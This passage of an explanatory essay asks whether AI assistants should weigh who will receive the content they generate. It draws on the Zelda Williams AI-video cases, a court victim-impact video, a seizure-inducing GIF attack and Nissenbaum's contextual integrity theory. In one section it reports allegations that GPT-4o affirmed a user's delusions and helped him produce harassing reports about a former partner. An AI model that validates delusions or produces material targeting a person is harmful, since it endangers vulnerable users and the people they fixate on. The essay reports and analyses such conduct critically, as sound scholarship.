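# Should AI assistants consider who will receive the content they generate?

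## What does it mean to judge a request by its recipient?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to turn down some requests, usually because of what the output would contain, such as instructions for a weapon. But people often use an assistant to make things they will send to somebody else, and the same joke, letter or video can please one person and hurt another. Little research directly addresses whether an assistant should consider the recipient. The closest work is on privacy and detecting harassment.

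On 6 October 2025, the film director Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. Robin Williams, the actor and comedian, died by suicide in August 2014, when she was 25. Smith (2025), in *Zelda Williams says ‘stop sending me AI videos of Dad’*, reprinted much of her Instagram post, which addressed two kinds of sender. She told those who thought she would enjoy the videos, or at least understand them, to "stop believing I wanna see it". She told the trolls that she had "seen way worse" and would restrict them and move on. She directed her plea to stop at people with "any decency", who had probably meant well. One person's post cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a sender can do harm without malice.

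Williams didn't name an AI tool in her post, but Smith connected its timing with Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI had just opened to invited users and that allowed depictions of dead "historical figures". Social networks were filling with clips of dead celebrities, including one of the zookeeper Steve Irwin tackling the stingray that killed him. The BBC's *Robin Williams' daughter pleads for people to stop sending AI videos* linked her complaint to a gentler trend of animating images of the dead, with captions like "bring your loved ones back to life". Some of the people who make those videos presumably treasure them.

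Zelda Williams's next complaint was different because it concerned a video that, so far as anyone has reported, its maker released to the public and never aimed at her. In August 2026 she and her brothers had revived their father's Instagram account, partly to counter what she called "rampant AI abuse of his voice and likeness", according to ABC News' *Why Robin Williams' kids revived his Instagram account* (2026). On 17 September an account on X posted a supposed private recording from 2013 in which he appeared to talk about conspiracies, as Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) recounts. Four days later she responded that the video was "clearly AI" and told whoever had made it to let him rest. She said she had "been shown" it, as Martinez quotes in *Robin Williams’ Daughter Zelda Calls Out Another AI Video of Actor*.

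### User, subject, recipient and audience

Ordinary talk about "AI videos of Robin Williams" does not distinguish between the several people involved. The *user* asks the assistant for the content. The *subject* is the person the content depicts or describes. A *recipient* is a particular person someone will send or show it to, and the *audience* is an open or unspecified group that may come across it.

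Suppose a fan asks for a clip of Robin Williams reading a bedtime story, posts it on TikTok and also sends it to Williams's daughter, Zelda. The fan is the user, Robin Williams the subject, Zelda Williams the recipient, and TikTok's viewers the audience, so nobody fills two roles. The *intended delivery* is the fan's stated or implied plan for where the clip goes. The videos of October 2025 hurt because people sent them to her. The fake recording was made for an audience, and she became a recipient only because someone passed it on. That person may never have used an AI tool, and no assistant could have taken the forwarding into account.

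In other requests the roles overlap. The subject of a threatening letter is often its recipient too, and a person who asks for a comforting message to reread at night is both user and recipient. In everyday correspondence, the roles are usually separate. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, lists requests that affect a specific person whom the assistant knows only through the user's account. In one, a tenant wants to complain to the landlord about a neighbour. The tenant is the user, the neighbour is the subject and the landlord is the recipient. If the complaint is unfair, it harms the neighbour, who never receives it. This harm comes through the recipient, unlike the harm to Zelda Williams, whom the videos hurt when they reached her.

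The difference between a recipient and an audience is a matter of degree. *Capable but Careless* (2026) studies agents, which are assistants that act through tools, for example by sending an email themselves. It includes a prompt instructing the agent to identify exactly who will read an output before drafting it. The reader could be a single named person, the members of a group thread, everyone on a calendar invitation, or the public visiting a storefront. A note in a calendar event can feel private, but everyone invited can read it, including outsiders, so it has a small audience. The prompt is meant to keep private details from the wrong reader, but the same distinctions apply when the aim is to spare a reader pain.

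Here, "recipient" always means a person. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, the recipient of a message is instead a software tool or function that the model calls, such as a web browser.

### How it differs from judging content, intent or consent

Recipient-aware judgment means deciding on a request partly by who is likely to receive the output and how it would affect them, whereas content-only judgment considers only what the output would contain. To test which one an assistant uses, one can change only the recipient of a request's output and compare the responses. An assistant that judges by content alone has no reason to treat the two requests differently.

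Nothing in the bedtime story clip is obscene, violent or insulting, and many fans would find it sweet. An assistant that considers only the content will make it for any of them, and also for a user who plans to send it to his daughter. An assistant that considers the recipient might decline that last request. Considering the recipient can also lead an assistant to allow content it would otherwise refuse. A page of personal insults looks like abuse, yet OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when users ask the model to roast them, it should generally put that request above its default policy against abuse. Those users are asking for insults aimed at themselves, unlike a classmate who gets the same page by text message. Sometimes the content is objectionable whoever receives it. A fabricated recording presented as real deceives whoever watches it, so the conspiracy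 video of September 2026 was objectionable before anyone knew that Zelda Williams would see it.

Judging a request by its recipient is more like judging the user's intent, because the user's own message is often the evidence for both. But intent concerns the effect the user hopes for, while the recipient's situation bears on the likely effect. Williams's senders meant to be kind, but their recipient was bound to suffer. Conversely, a man may ask for a Robin Williams clip to annoy a colleague, who may simply laugh. Discussions of harmful output tend to focus on intent. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, complained that others overlooked the user's part and wrote that "most toxic content comes from users prodding the AI". That may well be right about hate speech and pornography, the participant's own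 examples, but it poorly describes a fan who believes he is sending a present.

The Williams case cannot show that an assistant needs to consider the recipient separately from the subject's consent, because the subject and the recipient, his daughter, wanted the same thing. Donaldson (2026), in *Stop Making AI Videos of Robin Williams!*, describes Williams as explicit about not wanting anyone to use him in this way, and his daughter wrote that the videos were "NOT what he'd want". An assistant that considered only whether Williams had consented would also have spared her the videos.

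*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) presents three fictional scenarios about "deadbots", chatbots that imitate a dead person. In one, Henry, who is 67 and in palliative care, secretly builds a deadbot of himself for his grown children, Rebecca and Simon, to talk to. Henry is both the user and the subject, and he clearly consents, but nobody asks his children whether they want the deadbot. After the funeral, they each get an email inviting them to start talking to it. Rebecca finds the conversations surprisingly comforting at first, but later they drain her. Simon prefers to grieve in his own way and ignores the invitation, so the service sends him a barrage of reminders, some written by the deadbot. When Rebecca asks the company to switch it off, the company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance.

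In a contrasting scenario, Bianca makes a deadbot of her grandmother Laura, who died before such services were widely known and so never agreed to one. Bianca is both user and recipient, and she is delighted with the bot, at least until it begins inserting advertisements for food delivery into their conversations. Someone checking for Laura's consent would have found a problem on the first day, while someone considering Bianca's interests as recipient would have found none until the advertisements began.

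Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska use cases like Henry's to derive a principle of mutual consent, under which both the person imitated and the people who will talk to the imitation should agree, the latter explicitly and before the service first contacts them. (They call these people "service interactants" and use "data recipient" for the person who holds the dead person's messages and could supply them to build the bot.) The scenarios are thought experiments and provide no empirical evidence. The principle also fits a company offering a lasting service better than it fits ordinary correspondence, since nobody gets permission before sending a birthday card, a complaint or a letter ending a relationship. Recipient-aware judgment requires less than mutual consent, because the assistant can consider the effect on the recipient without first getting the recipient's agreement.

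### The layers that decide what an assistant produces

An assistant's answer is the joint result of several controls, and a developer could bring the recipient into any of them.

The most general of these documents is the model specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, which the developer uses in training and testing. OpenAI's version ranks instructions by authority. Users can override many of the defaults, including the one against swearing, but not the rules with the highest authority, which mostly prohibit things such as contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. The text changes often, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026.

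A specification describes how a model should behave, which may differ from how it does behave. OpenAI usually writes its specification zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and it gives several reasons why they fall short. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something contrary to it. Training can also never cover every situation, and a model may do the right thing in training for reasons that produce the wrong behavior in other situations. A sentence about recipients in a specification is therefore weak evidence of what the model will do when someone mentions a recipient.

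Developers use separate programs, called filters, to check requests to the model or its outputs and block some of them. They also monitor the system as a whole. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

Usage policies are the outermost layer. They are rules for people, and the developer enforces them on accounts. Project December, a website where customers could exchange text messages with a simulation of a dead person, originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recount that OpenAI reportedly ended the site's access for breaking the safety guidelines. The site suspended its service for a time, then returned with its own technology and continued offering to simulate the dead.

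These controls work with different information. A filter that scores only the finished video gives it the same score no matter who will receive it. Account enforcement can respond to a recipient's complaint, but only after the recipient has seen the video. The model receives whatever the user says about delivery before the video exists, and so would a filter that processed the whole conversation. The model's behaviour, and the specification and training behind it, are therefore the natural place to look for judgment that takes the recipient into account.

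### A weaker and a stronger form of the question

The question is whether an assistant should ever respond differently to a request because of who will receive the result, when the content itself would be the same. Besides complying or refusing, an assistant might ask a question, mention a concern, or suggest a different version. There is little dispute about adapting tone, since anyone who asks for help with an email to a grieving friend expects the help to suit the friend. The dispute is about harm and about cases where the user's wishes and the recipient's interests diverge.

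In the weaker form, an assistant should take the recipient into account when the user identifies one. The user can do this without giving a name, for example by writing "my sister" or by pasting a message and asking for a reply to its author. If a user asks for a clip of Robin Williams singing "Happy Birthday" and adds that it is for Williams's daughter, the assistant knows who the recipient is and only has to judge how she would react. If the assistant is an agent that sends the message itself, the task includes the recipient's address. OpenAI tells its model to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

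Under the stronger form, an assistant should infer a likely recipient when the user names none. If the same user asks for the same clip without naming a recipient, it might be for a fan page, a friend who loves *Mrs. Doubtfire*, or Zelda Williams. The assistant would have to estimate both how likely she is to get it and how much it would hurt her. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows the "downstream use" of what it writes. A wrong guess also harms a user who had no such recipient in mind.

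The weaker form also has a gap, because it depends on what the user chooses to disclose. *TrustMI* describes requests in which the user will send or publish the output immediately and unchanged, so the assistant relies on the user's account of the output's purpose and never sees how it is used. A troll who learns that mentioning Zelda Williams leads to a refusal will leave her out next time. But a fan who thinks the video will touch her has no reason to hide that it is for her, and she addressed her plea mainly to such fans.

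## When does the recipient change whether content does harm?

Recipient-dependent harm is harm that content does to one recipient but would not do to most others. The videos of Robin Williams hurt his daughter because she was grieving. A recipient may also have an illness that makes the content dangerous, have asked the sender to stay away, or have the power to act on what they receive. In other cases, the sender has built the content around the recipient's private history. These factors often occur together, but an assistant would need different information to notice each one.

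### A personal tie to the subject

Robin Williams's daughter can compare an AI clip of him with her own memories, while a stranger has only his films. People who were close to the person shown are likely to react strongly, but the reaction can be good. At a sentencing hearing in Phoenix on 1 May 2025, Stacey Wales played an AI video of her brother, Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas had shot dead in a road rage confrontation in 2021. Wales wrote the words herself. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) describes how the AI Pelkey forgave his killer and said that in another life they could have been friends. Wales said the video helped with healing, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*.

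Wales and Zelda Williams had each lost the close relative shown in the videos. Wales decided that her video should exist, chose what her brother would say and knew when she would see it, whereas strangers sent Williams clips she had never asked for. Two families are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that an assistant can't infer harm from bereavement alone and should also look for signs that the bereaved person wants the likeness.

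### A physical or mental vulnerability

In December 2016, John Rayne Rivello replied on Twitter to the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, with a rapidly flashing GIF that read "YOU DESERVE A SEIZURE FOR YOUR POSTS". The GIF loaded as soon as Eichenwald opened his notifications and set off an eight-minute seizure, according to ABA Journal's *Twitter user charged with aggravated assault for sending strobe image*. Eichenwald had written publicly about his epilepsy, most recently two months earlier, so Rivello needed no private information to choose this method.

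The GIF's flashes caused the seizure. Without the hostile words, they would presumably still have harmed Eichenwald and done little more than annoy most of his other readers. American courts treated the GIF almost as an object. A Texas grand jury's indictment listed "a Tweet" and the GIF among the components of a deadly weapon (quoted in Fortune, 2017). In Eichenwald's civil suit, Judge James Bredar called the GIF "a physical tool" and let a claim for battery go ahead, as Vogeler recounts in *No, You Can't Cyberzap People*. Eichenwald won that suit in 2020. Rivello also had imitators. Schneier on Security's *Attacker Causes Epileptic Seizure over the Internet* (2019) quotes a news report that the Epilepsy Foundation had filed criminal complaints against people who sent strobing GIFs to others with epilepsy.

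In Britain, the campaign for a specific offence began with Zach, an eight-year-old with epilepsy who was raising money for the Epilepsy Society. Trolls flooded the charity's profile with images and GIFs meant to cause seizures (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after visiting the online fundraiser.

The resulting offence, section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, has applied in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024 and carries up to five years in prison. It covers images that could cause a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, the kind that flashing light can trigger. The content alone is never a crime, and sending it is an offence only if the sender has no reasonable excuse and intends it to harm a viewer with epilepsy, where harm includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure. The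 sender may target someone he knows or suspects to have epilepsy, as Rivello did, or post to an audience that will foreseeably include someone with epilepsy, as Zach's trolls did.

"Sending" includes causing someone else to send, so a user who told an agent to post the GIF would presumably commit the offence too. The offence requires intent, a condition that suits a criminal law better than it suits an assistant. Someone who thoughtlessly forwards a strobing concert clip to an epileptic friend commits no crime under section 183, but the friend may still have a seizure.

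A mental vulnerability can make ordinary sentences dangerous in a similar way. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe over the conduct of her former boyfriend. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o endorsed his belief that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that powerful forces were watching him and that it was "natural to look over your shoulder". A novelist could ask for the same lines for a thriller and come to no harm. The man was both user and recipient, and by Doe's account he was in a severe mental health crisis. The police arrested him in January 2026, and a court later found him incompetent to stand trial. These are one side's allegations, and when Doe sued she had not seen his chat logs and relied largely on what he had sent her.

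### A wish not to be contacted

Doe also alleges that the man blind-copied her on emails that had nothing to do with her, including his correspondence with OpenAI. After the company suspended and then restored his account, he wrote to demand "monetary credit". OpenAI's support staff received a billing complaint, but to Doe each such email was proof that a man she had left was still fixated on her. She eventually obtained an emergency protective order. No edit to the complaint would have made it harmless to her, because the contact itself was harmful.

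Whether a sexual picture does harm can also depend on the recipient's wishes. A nude selfie may be harmless to a partner who asked for it but harmful to a stranger on a train. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 created an offence of "cyberflashing", which the barristers' chambers 5KBW describes as the first recognition in England and Wales that sending unsolicited nude images is a crime. The definition covers AI-generated pictures, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyberflashing as Priority Illegal Content*.

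If an assistant knows that the recipient has asked for no contact, it doesn't have to predict the recipient's feelings, because the recipient has already stated them. Zelda Williams did so publicly. But such a request doesn't settle every case. A father may have asked his former wife never to write to him again, but she still has to tell him if their child is in hospital.

### Power to decide something because of the content

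Wales made the video of her brother for the judge as well as for her family. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," she said (PetaPixel, *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court*, 2025). The video was one item among many, as ten people spoke at the hearing and nearly 50 submitted written statements (Martinson, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, 2025).

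The video opened with the AI Pelkey explaining that he was a version of the dead man "recreated through AI", so the judge, Todd Lang, knew what he was watching. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes extensively from the later appeal ruling, reports that Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He added that the forgiveness seemed genuine and reflected what he had heard that day about Pelkey's character. He then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest term he could, although prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Because he gave the maximum after hearing a message of forgiveness, it is hard to tell whether the video moved him towards leniency or severity.

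On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence and sent the case back for a new one. The headline of Gault's article attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but the phrase comes from Horcasitas's argument. The court did find that the video had prejudiced him, but its reasoning depended on whether the video was reliable.

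The judges compared the video with photographs from an earlier Arizona murder case, which showed a police officer's children at his graveside and had come close to the limit of what a sentencing judge may consider. Those photographs recorded something that had happened, whereas the AI video, the judges wrote, came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister" and erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes the fault as one of attribution. The judges held that no disclaimer could fix it, though they didn't object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. They couldn't establish exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had, and found that this made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair".

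The ruling covers what a judge may rely on at sentencing and does not prevent Wales from playing the video at a memorial service. The words would still be hers rather than her brother's, but relatives who knew that would not be harmed. Horcasitas lost a fair hearing because the judge watching the video was about to decide how long he would spend in prison. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing, which would make it clear that the words are hers.

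Lang, the recipient, was not hurt, so an assistant that considered only how he would feel about the video would have found no problem with it. The harm fell on somebody else, as it did with the tenant's unfair complaint to the landlord, so strictly speaking it was not recipient-dependent harm. But it depended on who the recipient was as much as Eichenwald's seizure did, so an assistant that considers recipients should also consider what they might do with the content.

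### Tailoring to one person

Doe's main complaint is about dozens of reports that she alleges her former boyfriend had ChatGPT write about her. They were in the style of a psychological assessment and used details of their relationship against her. They described her attempts to get him to see a professional as "weaponized concern". One report rated her on twelve dimensions, including "Truthfulness in Entry Contacts", and gave her a final score of 26%. Several named a citation style that doesn't exist, apparently to suggest the authority of the American Psychological Association.

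Doe told OpenAI in November 2025 that the man had sent such an analysis to her family, friends, business associates and managers. A stranger would probably have deleted it, but her relatives could recognise real events described in clinical language, and her managers had some power over her career. She alleges that he later used ChatGPT to encode a threatening message about her as a string of characters, then sent it to her and her family with instructions to paste it into any AI to decode it. Soon after she filed the suit, a judge ruled that his account should stay blocked and that OpenAI must give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

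Eichenwald already had epilepsy, and an assistant asked for a flashing GIF might have no way of knowing that. But a user who wants content tailored to someone generally has to tell the assistant about that person, which leaves evidence in the conversation. In Doe's case, much of that evidence was also in the output. A page that scores a named former girlfriend on her honesty looks bad even to an assistant that judges by content alone. However, best man's speeches, apologies and condolence letters also use private details, so their presence is weak evidence of harm unless the assistant also considers what the user is trying to do with them.

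### When the recipient makes doubtful content acceptable

Content that would otherwise look wrong can be acceptable because of who receives it. If a widow asks her son for an animated photograph of her late husband for their anniversary, and he asks an assistant to make it, a general rule against imitating dead private individuals would deny her a present she wants. OpenAI allows users to request roasts of themselves. A roast of a willing friend is similar, except that the assistant has only the user's word that the friend is willing. Even a willing friend may have agreed to jokes about his baldness but not about his divorce.

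A frank medical summary may be necessary for one reader and cruel to another. Suppose a summary says that a patient probably has three months to live and that the hospital suspects heavy drinking. The oncologist taking over the case needs to know both, and an assistant that softened them would put the patient at risk. But if the patient's teenage son opened the summary by mistake, it would be a cruel way to learn that his father probably has only months to live.

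British law on intimate images has similar exceptions. 5KBW lists one for sending a healthcare professional, acting in that role, a picture of a child under 16 who can't consent. A mother can therefore send a doctor a photo of her toddler's rash. Another exception covers pictures of a kind that family and friends normally share.

### The same video sent to six people

Suppose Martin died last spring, and his daughter Anna asks an assistant for a 30-second video of him. In it, he stands in his kitchen and says, "Come in, the kettle's on. I'm proud of you all, and I hope you'll keep the house." Anna sends the same file to six people.

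| Recipient | Situation | What changes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ben, Martin's son | He asked Anna to make the video for the anniversary of the death | His request makes it a welcome memorial |
| Clara, Martin's younger daughter | She has avoided even photographs of her father since the funeral | A personal tie to the subject |
| Ruth, Martin's widow | She has dementia and sometimes forgets that he is dead | A mental vulnerability |
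| Daniel, Martin's estranged son | He has told the family in writing to stop contacting him | A wish not to be contacted |
| The judge in a dispute over Martin's estate | She will decide whether the family must sell the house | Power to decide |
| Peter, Martin's brother | He owns part of the house, and stopped visiting in Martin's last months | Tailoring |

Martin used to greet Peter with the line about the kettle every Sunday, and Anna included it because she wants Peter to feel guilty and give up his share of the house. The other five take it for a homely touch and would hardly notice if she cut it, but Peter would be better off.

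Editing the video would not help Daniel, who would be just as upset by thirty seconds of Martin's garden. Ruth might enjoy it if someone sat with her, or she might go looking for Martin and have to learn of his death again. The judge may feel nothing, and the people at risk are the relatives who want to sell. A court dealing with an estate may apply different rules from a criminal court, but Anna would still be presenting her own wishes as her father's.

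The categories overlap, since Daniel and Peter have lost a father and a brother too. They also require different things of an assistant. It could identify the problem from one sentence by Anna about Daniel's letter, but Clara's reaction would be hard to predict even for someone who knew her. If Anna mentioned only Ben, the assistant would have good reason to make the video.

### Harms that do not vary with the recipient

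Some content does harm no matter who receives it. A sexual image of a real woman made without her consent wrongs her even if the recipient enjoys it. The British exceptions for doctors and families suit genuine photographs taken for medical care or in ordinary family life, and no doctor needs a fabricated nude to treat a patient. An assistant can therefore refuse to make such an image without knowing who will receive it. It can also refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent, since any recipient can pass them on.

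In such cases the recipient can still make the harm worse. If the recipient sends the fabricated picture to the woman's employer, she may lose her job, and sending it to her children harms them too.

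## What does contextual integrity say about recipients?

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, is the best-developed account of why it matters who receives something. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which older theories of privacy handled badly. Everyone in a supermarket queue can see what is in a shopper's basket, but the shopper may still object if a company records it every week.

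Nissenbaum's 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, sets out the theory more fully. In passages that Internet2, an American technology consortium, reproduces, she describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information mostly moves as people expect, not as a right to control information about oneself or to keep it from others. Those expectations differ between contexts such as healthcare, education and the family, because each has its own roles, purposes and norms, many of them unwritten. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary.

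### The five parameters of a flow

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. For example, a patient may tell a doctor something in confidence, a company may buy a mailing list, and the police may need a warrant.

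Nissenbaum's terms nearly match the ones used here. The sender is usually the user, or an agent that sends the message itself. Her recipient, however, can be an organisation as well as a person, and she describes recipients by their roles. For example, it matters that the recipient is a doctor "and not simply Person A", because a doctor has training and obligations that tell people what to expect.

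*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) uses a medical example to show how much the recipient matters. Patients accept that their doctor may share their information with a specialist, but they would be dismayed if the doctor sold it to a marketing company. The second case changes the transmission principle as well as the recipient, because the doctor sells the information.

Suppose Maya's doctor writes a letter saying that Maya has epilepsy and mails it without asking her. If the letter goes to a neurologist, Maya will probably be glad that the referral was quick. Sending it to her employer would break one of the firmest norms in medicine, even though the subject, sender, information and lack of fresh consent are the same.

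The recipient alone doesn't determine whether sharing information is appropriate, though. If Maya asks her doctor to write to her employer so that she can stop working night shifts, the letter is appropriate again, because the transmission principle has changed. Nissenbaum therefore insists on specifying all five parameters. She cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short scenarios whose details varied systematically. All five parameters affected people's judgments, and when a description left one out, different people could interpret it differently. The studies were about handling personal information and did not test reactions to fabricated content.

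Researchers have also based tests of language models on the theory. In one scenario from *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), a student who is owed a refund should give her bank details to the billing office but not to a fellow student.

### How a breach can be justified

When a new practice departs from an established norm, Nissenbaum calls it a *prima facie* violation, meaning it counts as wrong unless someone can justify it. She favors the established norm by default because she presumes it reflects a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since some norms persist because they suit the powerful.

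The evaluator then asks how the practice affects the interests of everyone involved and general values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. In Maya's case, the employer has an interest in knowing about her epilepsy, and she has an interest in keeping her job. Weighing those interests could go on indefinitely, but the purposes of healthcare provide a clearer reason against telling the employer. Patients who fear that their doctors will inform their employers may lie, change doctors repeatedly or avoid seeking help, and other people's health may suffer too.

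The same test can justify a breach of confidentiality. If Maya had a dangerous infectious disease, her doctor might have to report it to public health officials even if she objected. Nissenbaum accepts this because stopping the spread of disease is one of the purposes of healthcare.

### Applying the theory to generated content

The literature on deepfakes and privacy is growing, but no established work appears to apply contextual integrity to deepfakes, so extending this theory of privacy to them is an extrapolation. The theory does at least provide terms for treating the recipient as a separate variable, as the fan's bedtime story clip shows.

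| Parameter | The doctor's letter | The clip sent to Zelda Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya | Robin Williams |
| Sender | Her doctor | The fan |
| Recipient | A neurologist, or her employer | Zelda Williams |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | Unclear, because he never read the story |
| Transmission principle | Without asking Maya again | Without asking Zelda Williams |

The parameters also help to explain why Anna's video of her late father, Martin, affected her relatives so differently. Ben and Daniel are both Martin's sons, so they have the same role. But Ben asked for the video, whereas Daniel had told the family in writing to leave him alone, so the transmission principle differs. The judge has a different role, and a court has detailed norms about what may influence its decisions. Nissenbaum's colleague Anupam Datta has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient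 will use the information, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. This parameter would suit the judge's case well.

The vocabulary of contextual integrity is less helpful when the harm depends on someone's individual history. Anna and Clara are both Martin's daughters, but Anna wanted to make a video of him and Clara couldn't bear to look at his photograph. A norm about what people may send to the children of the dead would treat the sisters alike, so an assistant would need to know something about Clara herself.

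### A fabricated video may transmit no information

Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information. But when Martin's relatives watch him say he hopes they will keep the house, they learn nothing about what he hoped, because Anna wrote the line. If no information about Martin was transferred, there is arguably no flow to judge. *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?* (Lundgren, 2025) calls it "highly contentious" whether false information about someone can violate their privacy at all.

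Moosavian (2026), in *Saving 'Souls'*, argues that the English law on misuse of private information can cover false text and that courts could extend it to false video. This is an argument about how the law could develop. The law would protect the person depicted, so the argument doesn't show that a recipient has been wronged.

Nissenbaum gives a better reply in her work on inference. She discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. Customers expected Target to know what they had bought, but she argues that this didn't settle whether it was acceptable for Target to learn about a pregnancy too. The norms for a piece of information do not automatically apply to what someone produces from it. She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by pointing out that each ingredient is harmless.

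A video generator also makes something new out of old material. Being free to watch *Mrs. Doubtfire* doesn't entitle a fan to use Robin Williams's face and voice to make a new performance and send it to his daughter. The analogy is imperfect because the fan, unlike Target, isn't trying to discover something true.

But much generated content carries real information. Martin did greet Peter with the line about the kettle, and the reports about Jane Doe allegedly used real details of her relationship. A fake can also work like information if people believe it, as with the supposed recording of Williams talking about conspiracies. The objection is therefore strongest for content like the bedtime story clip, which uses no private details and which the fan and Zelda Williams both know is invented.

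### The recipient may be the one who is hurt

Contextual integrity suits cases in which telling a recipient something harms the person it is about. If Maya's employer learns about her epilepsy, for example, Maya suffers. The tenant's unfair complaint about a neighbour is a similar case. Contextual integrity is less suited to Zelda Williams's case, because the content hurt her as its recipient.

Philosophers writing about deepfakes have also concentrated on the person depicted. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that a pornographic deepfake wrongs that person if they did not consent, even though the image is fabricated. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that the wrong lies in overriding the person's authority over their own image, and that it can exist even when nobody is harmed. If this reasoning applies to the Williams videos, it explains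 why Robin Williams would have a complaint but not why his daughter is distressed.

However, Nissenbaum's evaluation covers the interests of all affected parties, which can include the recipient, and the purposes of the context. People send things to the bereaved mainly to comfort them, and a video that torments a grieving daughter defeats that purpose even if the person it depicts would have been delighted by it.

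However, an evaluation may never reach that stage. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, points out that a practice goes on to the moral evaluation only if someone has first flagged it as departing from an established norm. Anna breaks no obvious family norm by sending her mother, Ruth, a video of Martin, so an evaluator who followed the steps strictly might never consider that Ruth has dementia and may go looking for him.

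Nissenbaum had relaxed the procedure in 2019, six years before Prégent's paper. She wrote that when a practice has no reasonable precedent, an evaluator can map the flow of information and then go directly to interests, values and purposes. If a video of a dead man saying new things is such a practice, the evaluator could take Ruth's dementia into account after all.

Another way to include relatives is to treat them as partly subjects themselves. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) adds "secondary subjects" to the five parameters, meaning other people the shared data concerns, such as the others in a group photograph. Martin's plea to keep the house is partly about his family, and a video of Robin Williams as a father would partly concern his daughter. But this can't help recipients of content that has no subject in the relevant sense, such as the strobing GIF whose flashing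 gave Kurt Eichenwald a seizure.

### Norms for synthetic depictions are unsettled

The theory depends on established norms, and people haven't had long to establish any for AI videos of real people. Laws also vary between countries. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* describes a Danish proposal for a general right to one's own appearance and voice. Swedish law had no equivalent at the time. It required consent to use someone's name or image in marketing, but not their voice. The United States passed the Take It Down Act, which targets nude and sexual images, in May 2025. All these rules protect the person depicted, so even if countries agreed on them, they would not determine what someone may send to that person's daughter.

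When a practice has no established norm, an evaluator may borrow one from a similar practice, but Prégent argues that the choice of comparison can determine the result. Nissenbaum once evaluated how search companies log people's queries by comparing the web to a library. Librarians keep borrowing records strictly confidential, so she concluded that search companies should treat queries the same way. Prégent replies that newspapers and television news are also public sources of knowledge, and that an evaluator who started from their norms of open access might find nothing wrong with the logging.

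An AI video of a dead man raises the same problem. It resembles a framed photograph, which families pass around freely, and a forged letter, which is deceptive even if its contents are kind. It also resembles a biographical film, in which an actor speaks invented lines without deceiving anyone.

Prégent goes further, arguing that some technologies, such as the contraceptive pill and the World Wide Web, change a context's values along with its norms, so contextual integrity can be used to judge them only in retrospect. Van de Poel's criticism in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022) is milder. He thinks the approach may usefully supplement other methods but might miss some morally relevant effects of new technology, and that its conservatism could be a problem when new kinds of moral questions arise.

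Nissenbaum concedes that the relevant norms may sometimes be impossible to find, but says that other accounts of privacy based on social norms do no better. This is a weak defence for an assistant that has to answer a request today. A better defence is that people already have norms about sending depictions of the dead, even if this kind of depiction may be new. They knew long before AI that they shouldn't send pictures of a dead man to a daughter who has asked them to stop. An evaluator who relies on that norm stays within the context of mourning and doesn't need to borrow norms from libraries or newspapers, so Prégent's objection to comparing different contexts doesn't apply. The norm applies to sending the video, but doesn't settle whether anyone should make it.

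### The recipient's interest in being left alone

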